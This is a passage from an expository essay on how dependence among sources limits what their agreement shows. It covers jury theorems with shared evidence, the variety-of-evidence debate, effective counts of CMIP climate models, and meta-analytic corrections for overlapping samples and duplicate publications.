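According to Pivato's review, David Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders can also make a majority more reliable. Eleven independent voters who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority 75% of the time. If all eleven instead defer to a leader who is right 90% of the time, they will be right 90% of the time, even though they now count as one source.

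### When every juror sees the same evidence

In the opinion-leader model, voters who ignore the leader still have their own access to the truth. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real jurors rarely have such independent access. Condorcet's model requires each new juror to bring new evidence, as if every juror had inspected the crime scene from a different angle. But real jurors all hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits, and in most legal systems they may not use anything else.

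Whether the defendant is guilty therefore affects the votes only through the evidence that comes before the court. Someone who knows this evidence can't predict one juror's vote any better by learning another's, but someone who knows only whether the defendant is guilty can. Dietrich and List imagine an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. This observer will infer that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well.

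Evidence can point to the wrong verdict, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, or a juror can misread sound evidence. To separate these errors, Dietrich and List introduce an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as possible but does not know the truth. Evidence is misleading if even this observer would reach the wrong verdict. A juror's competence is the probability of voting as the ideal observer would. It must exceed one half for every body of evidence, but it may be 95% in a clear case and 55% in a confusing one.

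As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, so its reliability converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads one time in ten, no jury can be right more than 90% of the time. With eleven jurors who each match the ideal observer 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, so adding more jurors could raise this by at most six percentage points. The gain is limited because more jurors can correct each other's misreadings of the evidence but not misleading evidence itself. Dietrich and List contrast this result with earlier models of dependence, in which the majority's reliability usually still approached certainty, but more slowly.

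The same limit applies to what a reader may infer from a verdict. Let p₁ be the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, p₀ the probability that it points to innocence if the defendant is innocent, and L the ratio p/(1 − p), where p is the jurors' competence. In Dietrich and List's model, a unanimous guilty verdict from n jurors multiplies the odds of guilt by

[p₁Lⁿ + (1 − p₁)] / [(1 − p₀)Lⁿ + p₀]

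With p at 0.7 and both p₁ and p₀ at 0.9, four unanimous jurors multiply the odds of guilt by about 7 and ten multiply them by almost 9. No number of jurors can multiply them by more than 9, whereas ten independent sources that are each right 70% of the time would multiply them by 4,800. However many jurors agree, a reader who starts with a 10% probability of guilt should end at no more than 50%, and one who starts at even odds should end at no more than 90%, so neither would reach a 95% standard for conviction.

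A unanimous vote in a very large jury is also no more informative than an ordinary majority. If jurors match the ideal observer 70% of the time, a split of 70 to 30 already makes it practically certain which way the evidence points. The remaining doubt is about the evidence itself, and unanimity does not reduce it.

### Independence at the expense of competence

Dietrich and Spiekermann extend this reasoning from shared evidence to every common cause of the votes. In their example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating so that they can't copy each other. The advisers still rely on the same public data, which may make banks look healthier than they are. They also interpret the data with the same theoretical assumptions, such as a low correlation between the prices of certain credit default swaps, a form of insurance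 against default. Even weather that gives them all headaches could make them err together.

Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four notions of independence in their work on the causes of opinions. The notions differ in what someone must already know before one person's opinion stops being informative about another's. The table gives the conditions that guarantee each kind of independence when no opinion influences another.

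| Kind of independence | What one must know | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Nothing | The opinions have no common causes |
| State-conditional | The truth | The truth is the only common cause |
| Common-cause-conditional | All common causes | Always |
| Problem-conditional | All common causes and the truth | Always, unless the truth results from the opinions themselves or from separate factors behind different opinions |

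Condorcet's theorem usually assumes that votes are independent given the truth. Votes can also be independent overall but dependent given the truth. For example, two intelligence agents each watch a different suspect, and the suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. Each agent expects a meeting if their own suspect leaves. If nothing links the suspects' movements, the agents' opinions are independent. Knowing whether the suspects met makes those opinions dependent. If there was no meeting but the first agent expected one, the first suspect left home, so the second suspect must have stayed home and the second agent expected no meeting.

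The last two kinds differ when the truth is not a cause of the opinions. Suppose jurors learn that a defendant bought cyanide. The purchase influences their votes and made the murder easier to commit, so it is a cause of both the votes and the truth. Someone who knows about the purchase but not the truth cannot tell which votes are correct. A theorem about correct majorities must therefore condition on both the truth and the common causes.

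Holding all the common causes fixed restores independence, but it can violate Condorcet's other assumption, that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. People who are usually right may be usually wrong when their shared evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government whose advisers are each right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, with half the problems of each kind. A single adviser is right 74% of the time on average, compared with about 71% for a majority of 101 advisers and only 51% for a majority of 10,001, because a large group almost always gets the difficult problems wrong.

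The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. Independence is plausible only if we hold many circumstances fixed, including what the witnesses said. But competence then requires voters to be right more often than wrong under all circumstances, which is implausible because some witnesses lie convincingly. If we hold only the truth fixed, competence becomes plausible again, but the votes are no longer independent.

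Dietrich and Spiekermann's revised theorem still assumes that votes are independent given the problem, but it weakens the assumption about competence. Voters may do badly on some problems, as long as their competence exceeds 50% by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, they must be 60% competent at least as often as they are 40% competent. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their reliability does not approach certainty. It converges to the share of easy problems, on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share of problems on which each voter has exactly a 50% chance of being right. If 80% of problems are easy and voters are more likely to be wrong than right on the rest, the limit is 80%.

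The weaker assumption is more plausible than Condorcet's but still demanding. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend a simple version of it by arguing that voters who found themselves wrong more often than right could start reversing their opinions. They could do this only if they learned the right answers, and it would not help the advisers above, who are right 74% of the time and so have no reason to reverse their opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann also point out that the result is fragile. If 60% of problems are easy, and voters are right 90% of the time on those and 40% of the time on the rest, a single voter is right 70% of the time but a very large group only 60%.

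The revised theorem also gives a reason for discussion and education. In Condorcet's framework, large groups need neither, and discussion even seems harmful because it makes voters dependent. But if the share of easy problems limits a large group's accuracy, discussion and education can raise that limit by turning hard problems into easy ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group could still approach certainty in perhaps one situation, where every member generates new evidence, as when a series of doctors each run an independent test on the same patient.

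### Can dependent reports be stronger evidence?

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann found that when nobody knows whether an instrument works, varied evidence does not always support a claim more strongly than the same amount of uniform evidence. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or useless. A useless instrument gives a positive result with probability a, whether or not the claim is true.

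If a cheap kit that tests water for lead has r and a both equal to 0.2, one positive result multiplies the odds that the water contains lead by 2.25. A second positive from the same kit raises the combined multiplier to 7.25, while a second positive from a different kit of the same type raises it to only 5.1. A useless kit would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the repeated result is a sign that the kit works. A positive from a second kit is independent evidence about the water but weaker evidence that the first kit works.

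Bovens and Hartmann show that using two instruments is better than using one twice exactly when (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than one half. Using one twice can therefore be better only if the instrument is more likely to be useless than reliable. When it is better, the reason is the same as for the smoke alarms that miss the same fires. Joint false positives become somewhat more common, but joint true positives increase by a larger factor.

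They also found that a second positive report can reduce confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease with two symptoms, each of which occurs in 40% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. An assistant reports on both symptoms. The assistant has a 30% chance of examining the patient properly, and otherwise ticks 90% of boxes at random. The first tick multiplies the odds of the disease by 1.14, but the two ticks together multiply them by only 1.08. Even patients with the disease seldom have both symptoms, so two ticks are mainly evidence that the assistant is ticking boxes at random.

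Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as random, because many are biased and give the same answer each time. If a fifth of the useless lead kits always show a positive result and the others never do, a second positive from the same kit adds nothing, and the total stays at 2.25. One positive from each of two kits brings it to 5.1. If unreliable sources are modelled as biased in this way, independent sources are always better than a single source in comparisons of this kind.

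The exceptions return when independence is a matter of degree, though in Claveau's model they arise only if the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then allowed reports to concern different consequences of a hypothesis, like the two symptoms. They found that more varied evidence can be weaker even when the sources are probably reliable, and call the preference for variety at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, modelled instruments that make random errors even when they are reliable, and whose biases only partly determine their answers. They likewise conclude that what agreement shows depends on how one models unreliability.

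More dependence therefore does not always mean weaker evidence. But the advantage of repeating one test comes from failures that vary at random, which repetition can expose. An X-ray labelled with the wrong patient's name misleads every doctor in the same way, as do faulty data or a faulty method that many experts share. Claveau's biased sources model these cases better, and in that model a further report from the same source adds little or no evidence.

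### What the votes cannot reveal

Applying any of these theorems requires a number that describes the dependence, such as the average covariance, the influence of the opinion leader or the probability that the evidence misleads. The theorems show how this number limits a majority's accuracy, but not how to estimate the number from the votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modeling dependence in an adequate, transparent and tractable way is still a central challenge.

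In Dietrich and List's model, the votes alone may reveal little about how often juries are right. Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty, that evidence misleads equally often about the guilty and the innocent, and that juries are very large, with each juror matching the ideal observer 70% of the time. In about half of the trials, about 70% of jurors will vote "guilty", and in the other half about 30% will. The votes will divide this way whether the evidence misleads in 10% of trials or in 40%, although the juries will convict different defendants. The voting records of a court that is right 90% of the time would therefore look just like those of one that is right 60% of the time. To tell the courts apart, someone would need to know whether some of the defendants were really guilty, or how the evidence came about.

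## How many climate models are there in effect?

Climate scientists are better placed than that court, because they can compare their sources, climate models that simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, with observations. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from modelling centres around the world. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses these simulations in its reports. CMIP generally accepts output from any centre that wants to take part. Nobody selected the models to be independent, and some centres submit several versions of the same one.

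Correcting for this can change a forecast noticeably. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimates a 72% probability that warming will exceed 2 °C under a moderate emissions scenario using 13 selected models, and 85% using all 24 available models, which include extra variants of some of the 13.

### Why separate models make the same mistakes

Clouds and other small-scale processes are too fine for a global model's grid, so modellers approximate them with formulas called parameterisations. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reports that research groups share ideas for these formulas, the data they use to evaluate their models, and sections of code. Many models also have similar resolutions and numerical methods for solving the equations.

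Some groups copy an existing program, rename it and develop it further, and users who see only the new name may assume that the model is independent. Groups that write their own code often share methods, because they implement the same published formulas. Different groups also share evidence, because they tune uncertain parameters until their models reproduce the observed climate, and they use many of the same observations to do so.

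### Counting models by their errors

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) made what they believed was the first explicit estimate of the effective number of models in such a collection. For each season, they compared the 1979 to 1999 averages of 24 models from CMIP's third phase, CMIP3, with observations of 35 quantities, including air temperature, precipitation and cloud cover. At every point on a grid, they subtracted the observed value from the simulated one and divided the difference by the observed standard deviation there, which gave a map of each model's errors for each quantity.

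These maps had much in common. The average correlation between two models' maps ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. Averaging all 24 maps gives a common error pattern. For winter precipitation, the correlation between each model's map and this pattern ranged from 0.52 to 0.81.

Pennell and Reichler wanted to find similarities beyond the common pattern, so they removed it. They rescaled each map and the common pattern to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then subtracted from each map the common pattern multiplied by its correlation with that map, which left a remainder uncorrelated with the common pattern. The correlation between the two precipitation maps just mentioned fell from 0.36 to −0.13.

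They then estimated the effective number in two ways. One was the participation ratio, calculated from the correlations between the remaining maps. The other, which they call the Z-method, uses pairs of distant places. Each place has 24 remaining errors, one per model, and the method correlates the two lists of 24. If the models were independent, these correlations would vary by chance between pairs, and would vary more with fewer models. After a standard transformation, their variance would be 1/(M − 3) for M independent models. Similar models increase the variance because they behave like repeated data points. Pennell and Reichler therefore looked for the M that matched the observed variance.

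Averaged over all quantities, the participation ratio gave about 7.5 effective models and the Z-method about 9. For single quantities, the estimates ranged from about 3 to 15. They were low for smooth fields, such as temperature high in the atmosphere, and high for patchy ones, such as precipitation. Twelve models provided about three quarters of the information in all 24. By extrapolation, a 25th model would add only 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

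Dependence between models also varies by region. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5*, a 2020 study, found that models were more correlated in East Asia than in central North America. It suggests this may be because modellers have more observations in North America for calibrating each model separately.

### Keeping or removing the common error

When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in the maps, the participation ratio fell to between 3 and 4. The Z-method's estimate barely changed because the method removes the common error automatically, so this is no evidence that the common error is harmless. Correlating two lists of errors involves subtracting each list's mean, and the mean of the 24 errors at a given place is the common error there.

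The common error is the error of the 24-model average, so removing it hides the dependence that anyone relying on that average would most want to detect. Suppose 24 models all put the same rain belt in the wrong place and otherwise differ only by small, unrelated errors. Their participation ratio would be about 23 with the common error removed, but barely above 1 with it kept. The lower figure would be the accurate one, because the average would be hardly better than a single model.

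Even 3 to 4 may be too many for a plain average. If the models are about equally accurate, the formula for equally correlated sources implies that, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.6, an average of 24 models is equivalent to an average of between 4.3 and 1.6 independent ones. These correlations are not affected by an error that is the same everywhere on the map, like the constant bias of the bathroom scales. But part of the common error may come from the observations, because a faulty measurement affects every model's error map in the same way and so looks like a mistake that the models share.

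The higher figures of 7.5 to 9 describe how varied the models are around their common error, which helps in deciding whether another model would add variety. They do not show how much the models' agreement should raise confidence that the models are right.

### Counting models by ancestry

Another approach is to trace where the code came from. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, reconstructed the ancestry of 167 models, of which 114 took part in CMIP. Few models have public source code, so they relied on publications, CMIP's records and modelling centres' websites. They concentrated on the code for atmospheric physics, because clouds cause much of the disagreement about future warming. They identified 12 main families of models.

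The number of families depends partly on how one defines a family. Kuma and colleagues' 2022 draft lists 14 and counts the two largest separately, even though both descend from a model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It does so because they split in the 1980s and have since become large and diverse.

In the draft, the three largest families account for about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6, the project's sixth phase, up from about half in the third and fifth phases. One of these families grew from an American model with public code and another from a European model that many centres can license, so a family's size partly reflects how easily others can obtain its code. If all runs in a family gave the same answer and the families were independent, an equal-weight average of the CMIP6 runs would be equivalent to an average of about five independent models.

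Neither assumption holds. The six CMIP6 models descended from the atmosphere model of Britain's Hadley Centre closely resemble each other in how their clouds respond to warming. But climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, varies widely within the two largest families. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), in a summary of the study, explains that each modelling group tunes shared components separately, which can change a model's behaviour substantially. Judging dependence by family membership alone can therefore overstate it.

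Ancestry can also understate dependence, because models from different families may use the same theories, published formulas and tuning data. Pennell and Reichler's results suggest that this matters a great deal. After they removed the common error, nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But dropping six of these related models raised the effective number by less than 10%, so most of the redundancy must have had other causes.

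Measured errors reflect the combined effect of all these causes but do not identify them. Kuma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Remmers and others built hydrological models from known modules and could not fully reconstruct the models' ancestry from their output. Errors can also be measured only for observed climates. Two models may have different errors today and still share a flaw that matters only in a warmer world. Shared ancestry can be a reason to suspect such a flaw before observations could reveal it.

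Kuma and colleagues also weighted the models by ancestry, dividing weight among the oldest ancestors and then among their descendants. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, this lowered the average climate sensitivity in CMIP6 by about 0.25 °C and hardly changed it in CMIP5. The weighting closed roughly half of the gap between the two generations, which suggests that large families of sensitive models caused part of the increase from CMIP5 to CMIP6. This does not show that the lower figure is more accurate, since both generations may share errors.

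### Independent of what?

Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, question whether a count like Pennell and Reichler's has a sound theoretical basis. If CMIP3 contained eight independent models, each equally likely to overestimate or underestimate climate sensitivity, the chance that all eight would err on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The models' full range, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would then contain the true value with more than 99% probability. Annan and Hargreaves find this confidence unrealistic, given the limitations that all climate models share.

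The objection holds against anyone who treats the eight as independent estimates of the truth. But Pennell and Reichler had removed the error shared by all the models, which could put every model on the same side of the truth. They had also measured errors in the present climate, not in climate sensitivity. With three models, the same calculation would give a 1 in 4 chance that the truth lies outside the range, and with four models a 1 in 8 chance.

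Annan and Hargreaves argue that climate models are not independent given the truth, because their average does not converge on the observations as more models are added. They propose a weaker definition, in which two models are independent for a researcher who already knows the spread of all the models' outputs if learning one model's output would not change the researcher's prediction of the other's. Whether two models count as independent therefore depends on what the researcher knows, and a researcher who knows of no connection between them should treat them as independent.

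The test used 25 CMIP3 simulations, including nine pairs from the same institutes. In one example, a researcher has to pick out the output of an Australian model, CSIRO3.0, from 24 unlabelled sets. With no further information, each set has a probability of about 0.04 of being the right one. Seeing the output of the model's successor, CSIRO3.5, gives the researcher reason to favour sets that resemble it. Across all nine pairs, this strategy gave the correct set a typical probability of 0.09, so models from the same institute were not independent in this sense.

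Annan and Hargreaves also found that they could predict a model best by moving 40% of the way from the average of all models towards its relative. They therefore derive a weight of 1/1.4, or about 0.7, for each model in such a pair, while two exact copies would get 0.5 each. These corrections are small because they deal only with near-duplicates. Their definition deliberately leaves out observations, so a set of models could pass the test perfectly and all be wrong in the same way. The definition resembles Pennell and Reichler's count without the common error in this respect.

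Using observations brings a different difficulty, because even perfect models would have correlated errors. Weather is chaotic, so a perfect model would not reproduce the timing of the real climate's natural fluctuations. Its error would be its own fluctuation minus the real one, and every other model's error would contain the same real fluctuation. If all the fluctuations are equally large, the error correlation between two perfect models is 0.5. Abramowitz and colleagues report that two research teams have proposed treating models as independent in such cases when their errors have a correlation of 0.5 rather than zero. Averaging over two decades, as Pennell and Reichler did, reduces the problem but may not remove slow fluctuations.

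### Does weighting the models help?

In their review, Abramowitz and colleagues conclude that dependence has no universal definition and must be assessed for each application. Models should produce similar output for processes that observations constrain well, so similarity alone is a poor reason to reduce their weight. Choosing models only for accuracy is also risky. The review cites a study by Herger and others in which subsets chosen this way could produce a less accurate average than random subsets. The best subset also changed with the variable, region, period and set of observations.

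They therefore want researchers to test any weighting on data that was not used to set the weights. One way is to divide the historical record into two periods, but good observations often cover 60 years or less. Another is to treat one model as if it were the real world, set the weights using its simulated past, check the weighted forecast against its simulated future, and repeat this with each model in turn. In such tests by Herger and others, choosing models by how well they matched average temperatures improved projections for the 21st century, but choosing them by temperature trends did not.

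A scheme that fails this test is unlikely to work on the real climate, but passing is weaker evidence, because the model that stands in for reality shares errors with the models under test and is therefore easier to predict than the real climate. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient. As a general rule, they suggest using one model per institution, after removing near-copies from other institutions and adding clearly distinct models from the same institution. They expect this rule to become less reliable as institutions copy more from each other.

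Recent work on CMIP6 has not settled how to weight the models. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (2020) found that weighting lowered projected warming. But Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, found more warming than the unweighted models project. They weighted 37 models by how well each fitted global temperatures from 2016 to 2024. They estimate 0.58 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with the IPCC's 0.45 °C, although the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially.

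Jiang and colleagues tested their method on temperatures from 1961 to 2014 and on recent years they had held back, and found its uncertainty ranges well calibrated. They grouped runs by model name so that models with several runs gained no extra weight, but they did not correct for shared code. The six Hadley descendants therefore count as six separate models, and an exact copy of a model under a new name would double that model's weight relative to the others.

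*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) notes that weighting models for both performance and dependence has shown promise in specific applications, but finds no consensus on how observations of today's climate can constrain projections more broadly. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) also calls combining models into a single projection an unresolved problem. It discusses an alternative in which scientists keep several credible models and policymakers allow for the possibility that any of them is correct. This avoids choosing weights but doesn't protect against an error that all the models share.

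## How do meta-analysts correct for studies that share data?

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into an average that gives more weight to the more precise ones. The usual formula treats the studies as independent, so that the average's precision can be calculated directly from each study's standard error, a measure of how far chance may have moved its result. Studies that share data often share participants, and because meta-analysts can count these, they can sometimes tell how much of two studies' error comes from what they share, which climate scientists can seldom do for two models.

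### One trial, several reports

The simplest kind of overlap occurs when investigators publish the same trial more than once. Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, searched for every full report of a randomised trial of ondansetron, a drug for vomiting after surgery. They found 84 reports, covering 11,980 patients who took the drug. Nine of the trials accounted for 23 of the reports, so 14 reports (17%) were duplicates, as was 28% of the patient data. Without the duplicates, there were 70 trials and 8,645 patients who took the drug.

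The duplicates were hard to recognise. Only one report mentioned that another version would appear. Four pairs of reports on the same trial had no author in common, and some versions gave different patient numbers or described a different anaesthetic. Tramèr and colleagues had to write to the investigators to confirm suspected duplicates, and not all replied. The manufacturer's list of trials did not distinguish originals from duplicates.

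To measure how much the duplicates distorted the result, Tramèr and colleagues took the comparison with the most duplicates, a 4 mg injection against placebo, and calculated how many patients a doctor must treat to prevent vomiting in one of them. The number was 6.4 with the 19 original reports and 4.9 with six duplicates added, which they describe as a 23% overestimate of the drug's effect. Expressed as the share of patients who benefit, the figure rises from 15.6% to 20.4%, an overestimate of 31%.

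Counting the duplicates made the average look too precise and also shifted it toward a better result, because the three duplicated trials had much better results than the other sixteen (a number needed to treat of 3.9, against 9.5). If investigators had republished trials at random, the duplicates would still have made the average look too precise, but they wouldn't have pushed it in any particular direction.

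Ondansetron may be an unusually bad case. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* reports duplicates in 6.9% of meta-analyses by Korean authors. The researchers could recalculate two of these. Removing the duplicates lowered the average effect from 2.14 to 2.01 in one and made no difference in the other, although the researchers might have missed well-disguised duplicates.

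Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews and sets standards for them, requires reviewers to gather all the reports of a study and count the study once. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, from September 2026, lists clues that reports come from the same study, such as matching registration numbers, overlapping recruitment periods and similar sample sizes.

### Shared participants and shared control groups

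Studies with different authors and aims may still include some of the same people, often because they draw on the same patient registry. Suppose two studies estimate the same average from n₁ and n₂ people, c of whom are in both, and that people vary independently with variance σ². Multiplying the two studies' total errors gives one product for every pairing of a person in the first study with a person in the second. Products that involve two different people average zero, while the c products in which both errors belong to the same person average σ². Each study divides its total by its sample size, so the covariance of the two averages is cσ²/(n₁n₂). Their standard errors are σ/√n₁ and σ/√n₂, and dividing the covariance by both gives the correlation:

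c / √(n₁n₂)

The correlation is 1 if both studies use exactly the same people, as when many analysts work on one dataset, although different methods may still produce different answers. If two studies of 400 people each have 200 people in common, the correlation is 200/400, or 0.5, the same as for the two doctors who shared half their patients.

Suppose each of these two studies measures an average change in blood pressure with a standard error of 1 point. Pooling them as if they were independent gives a standard error of 1/√2, or 0.71. The correct figure is √(1.5/2), or 0.87, which is 22% larger. A pooled change of 1.5 points would be statistically significant by the first figure but not by the second. If blood pressure had not really changed, a test that assumes independence and is designed to give a false positive 5% of the time would give one 11% of the time. With ten such studies that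 all include the same 200 people, the rate would be 40%.

If the studies measure different outcomes, the shared people matter less. LeBlanc, Zuber and colleagues (2018), in *A correction for sample overlap in genome-wide association studies*, show that one must then multiply c / √(n₁n₂) by the correlation between the outcomes. If a single trial of a tutoring scheme reports both reading and spelling scores, all of its pupils contribute to both results, so the correlation between the two estimated effects is roughly the correlation between the two scores. Researchers rarely publish the figures needed to calculate this correlation (*Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression*, 2014).

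Two comparisons that share a control group are correlated even if no treated patient appears in both. Suppose a trial gives drug A to 100 patients, drug B to another 100 and a placebo to 100 more. If the placebo group happens to do badly, both drugs will look better than they are. The placebo group contributes half of the variance in each comparison, so the correlation between the comparisons is again 0.5. If the placebo group had 200 patients, it would contribute a third of the variance, and the correlation would fall to 0.33.

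*Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, describes two solutions. Reviewers can merge the treatment groups into a single comparison, which makes sense if their question concerns both drugs. Otherwise they can use network meta-analysis, which analyses all the groups together and accounts for the placebo group that the comparisons share. Some reviewers instead assign half of the placebo patients to each comparison. This only partly solves the problem, because both comparisons still use the same placebo result.

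### What each correction needs

If meta-analysts know how many observations the studies share, they can include the covariances between the results directly in the calculation. Bom and Rachinger (2024), in *Accounting for sample overlap in economics meta-analyses*, do this for economics, where many studies reuse the same national statistics. In one meta-analysis of how public capital affects output, about half of the estimates used American data, and the vast majority of samples included the years 1970 to 1985. Meta-analysts can usually work out the overlap from the countries and years each study covers. Bom and Rachinger use this overlap, along with the sample sizes and standard errors, to estimate the covariance of every pair of results, then choose the weights that make the average most precise.

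For example, suppose a third study of 400 people joins the two in the blood pressure example and shares no participants with either. The best weights are 43% for the new study and 29% for each of the others. The standard error is then 0.65, compared with 0.67 for equal weights, so reweighting hardly helps. Accounting for the overlap helps more by preventing the meta-analyst from reporting a standard error of 0.58, which would be correct only if all three studies were independent.

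Zhang, Friede and Mathes (2026) write in *Identifying the potential of sample overlap in evidence synthesis of observational studies* that the number of patients shared between studies is rarely available outside genetics, and that they know of no established guidance on how to identify and account for shared patients. Their method starts from the places and dates that studies report. If one study uses records from 2021 and 2022 and another only from 2023, they cannot share records. A meta-analyst can then pick the largest set of studies that cannot overlap. This avoids double counting but may discard independent evidence, since two studies of the same region and years may have no patients in common.

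Studies can also be dependent without sharing data. *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates* (Hedges, 2010) distinguishes correlated estimation errors from correlated true effects. For instance, a clinic with unusually skilled therapists may achieve larger effects in all its trials, even if every trial recruits new patients. Multilevel models suit this situation because they estimate how much results vary between clinics, between trials at the same clinic, and by chance. If most of the variation is between clinics, a tenth trial from the same clinic adds little. These models need several clinics with several trials each, and a correct record of which clinic ran each trial. The simplest ones also assume that chance errors are independent, so they do not replace the covariance formula when trials share patients.

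Robust variance estimation doesn't require knowing the covariances. *Robust variance estimation in metaregression with dependent effect size estimates* (Hedges, Tipton and Johnson, 2010) introduced it to meta-analysis. The meta-analyst groups results that may depend on each other, such as all the results from one study, and calculates how far each lies from the pooled average. The method adds up these deviations within each group, then squares the sum. With equal weights, three results that each lie 2 points above the average contribute 6², or 36, to the estimated variance. Squaring the deviations separately, as if the results were independent, would give only 12. Deviations of +2, −2 and +2 would contribute 4. Over many groups, results that tend to err in the same direction therefore increase the standard error, whatever the reason for their dependence.

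Meta-analysts still have to choose what Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021) call a working model for the dependence, which determines the weights. A poor choice makes the average less precise but does not invalidate its standard error. The method needs many groups, though simulations by Hedges, Tipton and Johnson suggest 20 to 40 studies may be enough. With fewer, its significance tests can be unreliable, and statisticians have developed corrections for small samples.

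The groups must also be independent of each other, so grouping results by study does not help if different studies share patients. A meta-analyst could group together all the studies that use one registry. But if every study uses that registry, only one group remains, and there is nothing to compare it with.

### Finding shared people in genetic results

Geneticists can estimate overlap without knowing who took part. A genome-wide association study tests a very large number of genetic variants to see which are more common in people with a trait, such as diabetes. Research teams often use the same public data for their control groups. In 2009, Lin and Sullivan derived the correlation between two such studies from the numbers of cases and controls they share. *PASTRY* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the standard method. If two studies each have as many cases as controls and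 share all their controls, the correlation is 0.5, as in the placebo example.

Kim and colleagues also found that small errors in this correlation can matter. Such errors arise because Lin and Sullivan's formula assumes that a variant has no effect. Kim and colleagues simulated five studies that shared all their controls, using variants with a frequency of 10%. The correlation was about 0.57 for a variant that multiplied the risk of disease by 1.3, and 0.46 for one that divided it by 1.3. The standard method, which used 0.5 for both, detected the harmful variant 80% of the time but the protective one only 56% of the time. Dividing the controls among the studies would have detected either variant about 70% of the time, but this requires individual data.

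When nobody knows how many people two studies share, geneticists can estimate the effect of the overlap from the published results. Most genetic variants have little or no effect on a given trait, so the small associations that a study finds for them are mostly due to chance. These chance associations are correlated between two studies only if the studies share people, so their correlation across thousands of variants estimates the correlation due to overlap. In effect, geneticists are checking whether two sources make the same errors on thousands of questions where the correct answer is already known to be "no effect".

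Results can also correlate because related traits have some genetic causes in common. *Large-scale cross-cancer fine-mapping of the 5p15.33 region reveals multiple independent signals* therefore excluded every variant with even weak evidence of an effect before comparing results for different cancers. Six pairs of cancers had correlations above 0.05, and records confirmed that the studies in all six pairs shared controls.

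Another method, LD score regression, uses the fact that variants inherited together with many neighbours tend to reflect more real effects. It plots the product of the two studies' results for each variant against a score for how many neighbours the variant represents. As *Novel loci for childhood body mass index and shared heritability* explains, shared genetic causes determine the slope of the fitted line, while people who are in both studies affect only its intercept, the height at a score of zero. But *EraSOR* notes that differences in ancestry and environment within the samples also affect the intercept, so it is not a direct measure of overlap.

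Ignoring overlap can produce many false findings. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated pairs of studies in which none of 100,000 variants had an effect, and used the results of one study to help interpret the other. When the samples overlapped, an average of 245 variants passed the test. None did when the samples were separate, or when the researchers corrected for the overlap.

In *A resource of "bottom-line" variant associations for 1,281 complex traits*, Nguyen, Büyükgöl and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real data. They pooled published studies for 270 combinations of a trait and an ancestry group, and obtained 270,492 associations without correcting for overlap but 45,272 with a correction inferred from the published results. To check the uncorrected method, they pooled all but the largest study of each trait and looked for the resulting associations in the largest one. Only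 27% appeared there. Even this figure may be too high, because a very large study often includes participants from earlier ones and so may repeat their flukes.

Nguyen and colleagues first tried to remove overlapping studies by hand, but found this impractical. One study of blood lipids combined 159 groups of people with European ancestry, including more than 225,000 people from an American veterans' programme. The programme's own later study included more than 390,000 people. Dropping either study would have discarded many people who appeared only in that study.

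### Reviews of the same studies

Reviews overlap too, when they include the same studies. Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, introduced the corrected covered area (CCA) to measure this in overviews, which summarise several reviews of a topic. To calculate it, they draw up a table with a row for each distinct study and a column for each review, and tick a cell if the review includes the study. With r rows, c columns and N ticks,

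CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r)

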